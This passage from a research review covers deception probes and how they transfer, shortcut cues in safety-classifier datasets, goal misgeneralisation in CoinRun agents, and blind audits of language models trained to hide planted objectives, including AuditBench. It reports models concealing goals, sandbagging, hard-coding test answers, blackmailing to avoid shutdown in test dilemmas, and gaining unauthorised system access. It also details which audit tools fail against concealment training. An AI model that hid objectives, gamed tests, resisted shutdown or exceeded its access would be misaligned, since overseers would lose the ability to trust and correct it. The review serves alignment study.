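In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by restricting which directions a probe can use. They trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them in other settings. They first computed the training activations' principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, each at right angles to the others. They kept the top 100 and looked for a smaller set among them that would transfer.

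One method picked components one at a time, using labelled examples from the test setting. It selected 8 to 15 on average and gives an idea of the best achievable result. In the other method, which used no test data, a language model described each component from the responses at its two extremes and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The researchers kept 19 components with the highest rating.

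| Test setting | AUC, all activations | AUC, chosen by description | AUC, chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing by description closed 78 percent of the gap in the first setting and 25 percent in the second. In a third setting, the ordinary probe already transferred well. The components the ordinary probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred best, which fits the idea that the probe had learned cues specific to the role-play data.

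The descriptions did not always show which components were helpful. One component that helped in both settings got a low rating because it seemed to contrast language about medical leave with language about projects. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and did not remove any components to test their effects.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model answer the same questions while playing each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, computed principal components from these averages and trained probes on the first three. They did the same for sycophancy. Across ten datasets, these probes transferred better than ordinary probes for most combinations of training and test set, with the largest gains where ordinary probes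 had done badly. Some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset.

The main experiments used a model with only 3 billion parameters, with supporting results from one with 8 billion. A probe built from characters the model plays may detect which role it is playing instead of whether its statements are true. The test in which one character gives both true and false answers would show which of these the probe detects.

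Models may not represent truth along a single direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work in only one. A measure of the angle between two probes' directions predicted how well they would transfer. The general directions were useful for detection, but changing the specific ones had more effect on the model's behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also finds that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it. A probe could therefore work well as a monitor even if it reads a direction the model does not rely on.

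### Control sets for harm and honesty

For detectors of harmful requests, the nearest equivalent of a cue-conflict image is a pair of requests with the same topic and vocabulary but opposite purposes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for unsafe requests, creates such pairs by rule and presents intent as the only difference the classifier can use. But each harmless version also takes the viewpoint of a defender or scholar and ends by ruling out operational detail, so a classifier could learn to recognise that ending instead of intent.

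Adding more pairs does not remove a cue that they all share. This would hold even for the 474,445 pairs, written from 31 public sources, that *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) draws on.

A cue is easier to remove when it belongs to a separate part of the input. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) pairs each of 198 images with one harmless prompt and one harmful prompt, so a classifier given only the image must have an AUC of exactly 0.5. The prompt still determines the label, so the dataset does not control for shortcuts in the wording.

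A full conflict test needs both harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests in ordinary language. Neither XSTest nor Schwarz's pairs set out to provide the second kind.

Part of what makes a request harmful may not be in the text at all. Schwarz writes the correct label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I the sender's intent and C the context, including whether the sender has permission. If a security team and an intruder send the same text with no other information, their requests produce the same activations and any probe gives them the same score. Schwarz therefore labels only the action that a request asks for, which makes the labels checkable but leaves out some of what a safety policy cares about.

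A control set for deception needs evidence of what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs their lies supposedly contradict. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times with no incentive to lie and discarded the question if the answers did not match the facts. This works for questions about the shape of the Earth, but is harder for a model's statements about its own plans, because researchers have no independent record of those plans.

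## Audits of goals and decisions in trained models

A probe scores one request or answer at a time. In an audit, researchers try to establish what a trained model does across many situations and what it is pursuing. The intended concept may be a goal, or a standard such as equal treatment, and the proxy is whatever the model learned to pursue or weigh instead.

### Game-playing agents with a proxy goal

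In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels and rewarded them only for getting the coin. Because the coin was always at the far right during training, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

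The score alone can hide this failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would, so their agent may not have ignored the coin entirely.

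Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels broke the correlation and greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

In a maze version of the cue-conflict test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, following colour over shape. In another of their games, an agent earned reward by opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

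The same paper defines the failure formally. Let τ be the path an agent takes. The definition compares two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

R is a possible goal, and d is a fixed rule for reacting to what is in view. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device, so some goal explains the path better than a fixed rule does. The researchers generated several kinds of path in a small grid world. The probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The formula uses only the path, so "goal" here describes behaviour. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

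### What inspection of a CoinRun agent found

A year before that study, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined the internals of a CoinRun agent in detail in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Like the later agents, it had two outputs, an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates how likely the agent is to complete the level. Training uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor.

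The researchers compressed the activations of a middle layer into a few features and looked at the parts of the screen where each was strongest. They found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and walls. They then computed how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate and found that coins raised it.

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while losses to other causes hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent relied on the feature. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent lost 32.2 percent of levels to them. This is well above the edited agent's rate, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

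The agent they had examined also had the proxy goal. When the coin is moved, the agent runs past it to the end of the level unless it happens to touch the coin on the way. The levels with moved coins came from a slightly different version of the game, which may account for some of the change. The coin feature was a correct finding about the training levels, but every coin there was beside the end wall, so a feature that responded to "coin beside a wall" would have looked the same.

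The analysis contained a hint of this. At one point the critic's estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin. The researchers also found features for walls. But neither finding would have looked like a warning unless someone already suspected that the wall mattered.

Langosco's team later compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Researchers could have found the problem in advance by painting out the coin in the training levels and making the same comparison. Heatmaps for the same critic were less clear. They highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but didn't show whether the coin affected the estimates.

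Even a correct account of the critic would not have fully predicted the agent's behavior. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value. An auditor who inspects the part of a network that estimates value may therefore find a different proxy from the one that controls the network's actions.

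Hilton and colleagues propose a diversity hypothesis that helps explain the miss. It holds that features become interpretable only where the training data vary. When they trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4 and 53 percent of the features interpretable, depending on the agent and the judge. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70 to 96 percent. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, inspection works worst on cues that never vary separately in training, the same cues that produce proxy goals.

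### A blind audit of a language model

A CoinRun agent can have only a few plausible goals. For a language model the list is much longer, so Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal they had not been told about. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one group prepared the model:

1. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
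2. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents that presented these biases as real.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.
4. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

The model also exploited the five biases it had not practised, and new ones that the researchers described to it during testing. The only link between putting chocolate in an omelette and the other behaviours is the belief that reward models favour them. Anthropic therefore concludes from the model's behaviour that it had a general objective of pleasing reward models.

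Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour. They had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

Three teams succeeded, and the one without access to the training data failed. The key step for the successful teams was finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases, after which they could read off the list of biases or ask the model for it. Because only one team lacked the data, and the teams also differed in their access to the model, the result can't show how much of the failure came from the missing data.

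The teams learned a good deal from the model's behaviour. They noticed many quirks in ordinary conversation, and the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the opening of a private-looking note, the model sometimes continued it with a reminder not to mention reward models. Later work found that the same model was more likely to reveal its secret when it had to write the user's side of a conversation, a task its training had not covered.

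The fastest successful audit used a sparse autoencoder and took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features it activated, and found one that responded to training documents about reward-model biases.

Anthropic later found the documents just as easily without using the model, by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. The feature had seemed to offer a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, but it may have only matched the topic, since both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems misbehaving.

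The autoencoder did better than searching the data in a harder case. Searching for text similar to a recipe for a chocolate omelette returns only more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is the strongest internal evidence in the experiment, because it links a particular behaviour to a stored belief. However, the researchers who found it already knew the answer, and Anthropic says the work does not establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

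### AuditBench

Human teams can audit a model only once, since they know the answer afterwards. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a public copy of the reward-pleasing model for further tests, but one model is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent.

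The models share 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation. Others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of praising only researchers from Anthropic, appear only in particular contexts. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training Llama 3.3 70B on sample conversations that displayed the behaviour or on documents that described it.

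They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used examples of discreet answers. The stricter one, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised confessions. Before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 percent. After KTO, both rates were 2 percent or less.

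The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model it was auditing and in most set-ups had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of tool and model 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|---|
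| None | no | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | no | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | no | 53.2 |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with prompts from a helper model | no | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without a helper | no | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | no | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3 |

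The three best tools don't use the model's activations. They get the model to respond outside its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to withhold information, and the helper model supplies many varied prompts. On its own, the auditor rarely used these techniques. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

Whether access to internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The next table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over five internal tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which decodes middle layers into words), and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations).

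| Planting method | Milder training against confession | Stricter training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Sample conversations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

Internal tools therefore helped only with the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points.

An internal tool helped most with a model that argued against AI regulation. With chat alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found features for AI governance and regulation, questioned the model about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the helper-driven techniques. This model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to refine their tools, so the tools may work less well on a new model.

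No internal tool helped the auditor with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The favouritism depended on who was asking, and the tools that read activations mostly ran on generic prompts that didn't mention Anthropic. When the model had to write user messages, it wrote them as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor tried the same introduction and discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

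The auditor sometimes failed even when a tool had produced the right evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty, by contrast, produced misleading evidence, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor investigated them.

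These results show only how useful the tools are to one fairly small auditor model. A stronger auditor might choose better prompts without a helper and learn more from the features it sees. It might also do better with chat alone, so it is hard to predict which tools would benefit most. Ten guesses per audit is also generous, because ruling out nine wrong ones would take time in a real audit.

### Race and gender in simulated hiring

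The behaviours in AuditBench were planted, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for unplanned bias in hiring decisions, which companies already delegate to language models. They gave the models real information technology CVs, changed only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. They measured bias as the difference between the groups' interview rates.

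Comparing a model's answers on two CVs that differ only in the name is an unusually clean test of a value. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from the name, so nobody has to judge which candidate deserves an interview.

All the models received one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, and racial bias in the four open-weight models stayed below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the bias of Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a bias of 6 to 9 points.

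Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias remained about as large when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, so that language does not seem to explain it. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back.

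Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications. The researchers also examined 63 CVs where changing the name had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and again found no mention of either. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have found plausible grounds for each decision.

For the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks also edited the activations. At each layer they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, for example texts about Black and about white people, rescaled it and set its length to 1. This gives a direction u. As in the P-ClArC projection, they then set every activation to a fixed value along u, in this case the midpoint between the groups:

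b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' average activations. If their values along u are 3 and 1, then b = 2, and the edit sets every activation's value along u to 2. This removes the difference between the groups along u but keeps the activation within its normal range. Setting this value to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

The edit reduced bias to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. It changed the average acceptance rate in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points, so the models had not begun to accept or reject everyone. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU, used to measure general ability, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

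The result is more convincing because the directions came from short artificial texts that looked nothing like the CVs. Another test replaced the names with membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the same edit removed most of this bias. A direction learned from names and explicit statements of race would be unlikely to capture differences in the colleges' prestige, so the models had evidently inferred race and relied on it.

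The evidence for the three commercial models is only behavioural, because outsiders can't edit their activations. In the open-weight models, the edit shows which information drove the difference between groups, but not why the bias appears with realistic details or why it has this direction. The researchers first found the bias by swapping names, without looking inside any model.

### Values that take hold only in familiar situations

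Models told to be fair in the hiring prompts complied only in simple settings. Training can fail in a similar way. Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop this. It attributes the problem mainly to harmlessness training data that consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acts by itself with software tools.

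Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three test dilemmas.

| Extra training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | 1 |
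| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 | about 1 |

The models in the last two rows do equally well on the test, but their results differ elsewhere. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did best, even though its training data looked least like the test. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

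This fits the pattern of a shortcut. The rules "behave well" and "behave well in scenes like this one" lead to the same answers on the training dilemmas, so a test built from similar scenes can't distinguish them. This also makes such training risky, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, because the training lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour and so removes a warning sign.

Two other observations support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name. Adding descriptions of irrelevant software tools to ordinary harmful requests improved behaviour in the dilemmas, so the model may have linked its caution to the format of a plain chat.

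All of this evidence is behavioural. The researchers did not identify a feature for "familiar dilemma" or remove one to see whether caution disappeared, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why some data generalise better. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Interpretability team priorities update*, where this appears, sets out research plans, so the claim is better read as an informed judgement than as a separate experimental result.

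### How planted objectives differ from unplanned ones

Researchers who plant an objective in a model know the right answer, so they can grade an audit against it. Planted objectives may also be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. An objective that emerged gradually over training might not leave such a compact trace. In the 2025 audit, a small set of documents fully explained the planted objective, and Anthropic warns that real faults may not have a similar set of documents behind them.

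AuditBench contains some evidence on this. Some of its models were trained on documents that describe the behaviour, and others on sample conversations that only show it, which is closer to how a model would pick up an unplanned habit. The models trained on conversations disclosed the behaviour much less often, even before any training to hide it, and were harder to audit. If unplanned objectives are more like those planted through conversations, the success rates for models trained on documents overstate how well audits would detect them.

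Planted objectives could also be harder to detect, because researchers train these models specifically to deny what they do, whereas an ordinary model with an unwanted behavior may have no such training. The hiring models' reasoning did not reveal their bias, but there is no evidence that they were concealing it, and swapping names exposed it at once.

The faults Anthropic has described in its deployed models differ in form from most planted ones. In the summer of 2026, Claude models running in security tests without their usual safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company gave this explanation while its detailed analysis was still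 under way. Both problems are ways of handling a task, rather than secret goals that an auditor could name in one of ten guesses, and they may appear only under pressure.

For such cases, auditors need to know what a model was computing when it acted. Lindsey gives this as one reason the interpretability team has moved from a long-term attempt to explain whole networks towards investigating actual incidents. Another is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read. However, these investigations start from a known incident, which makes them easier than finding a fault before it has caused an incident.

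The 2020 CoinRun agent comes closest to a fair test of that harder task. Its developers didn't deliberately plant a fault, and skilled researchers inspected it closely, but others discovered its proxy goal only when they moved the coin. However, it is a single small network, and the researchers who inspected it weren't looking for such a goal. A larger test could give auditors earlier versions of models whose unplanned faults emerged later. Grading would be difficult because no one could list all the faults in advance, whereas Anthropic had a full list of the 52 biases in its test.
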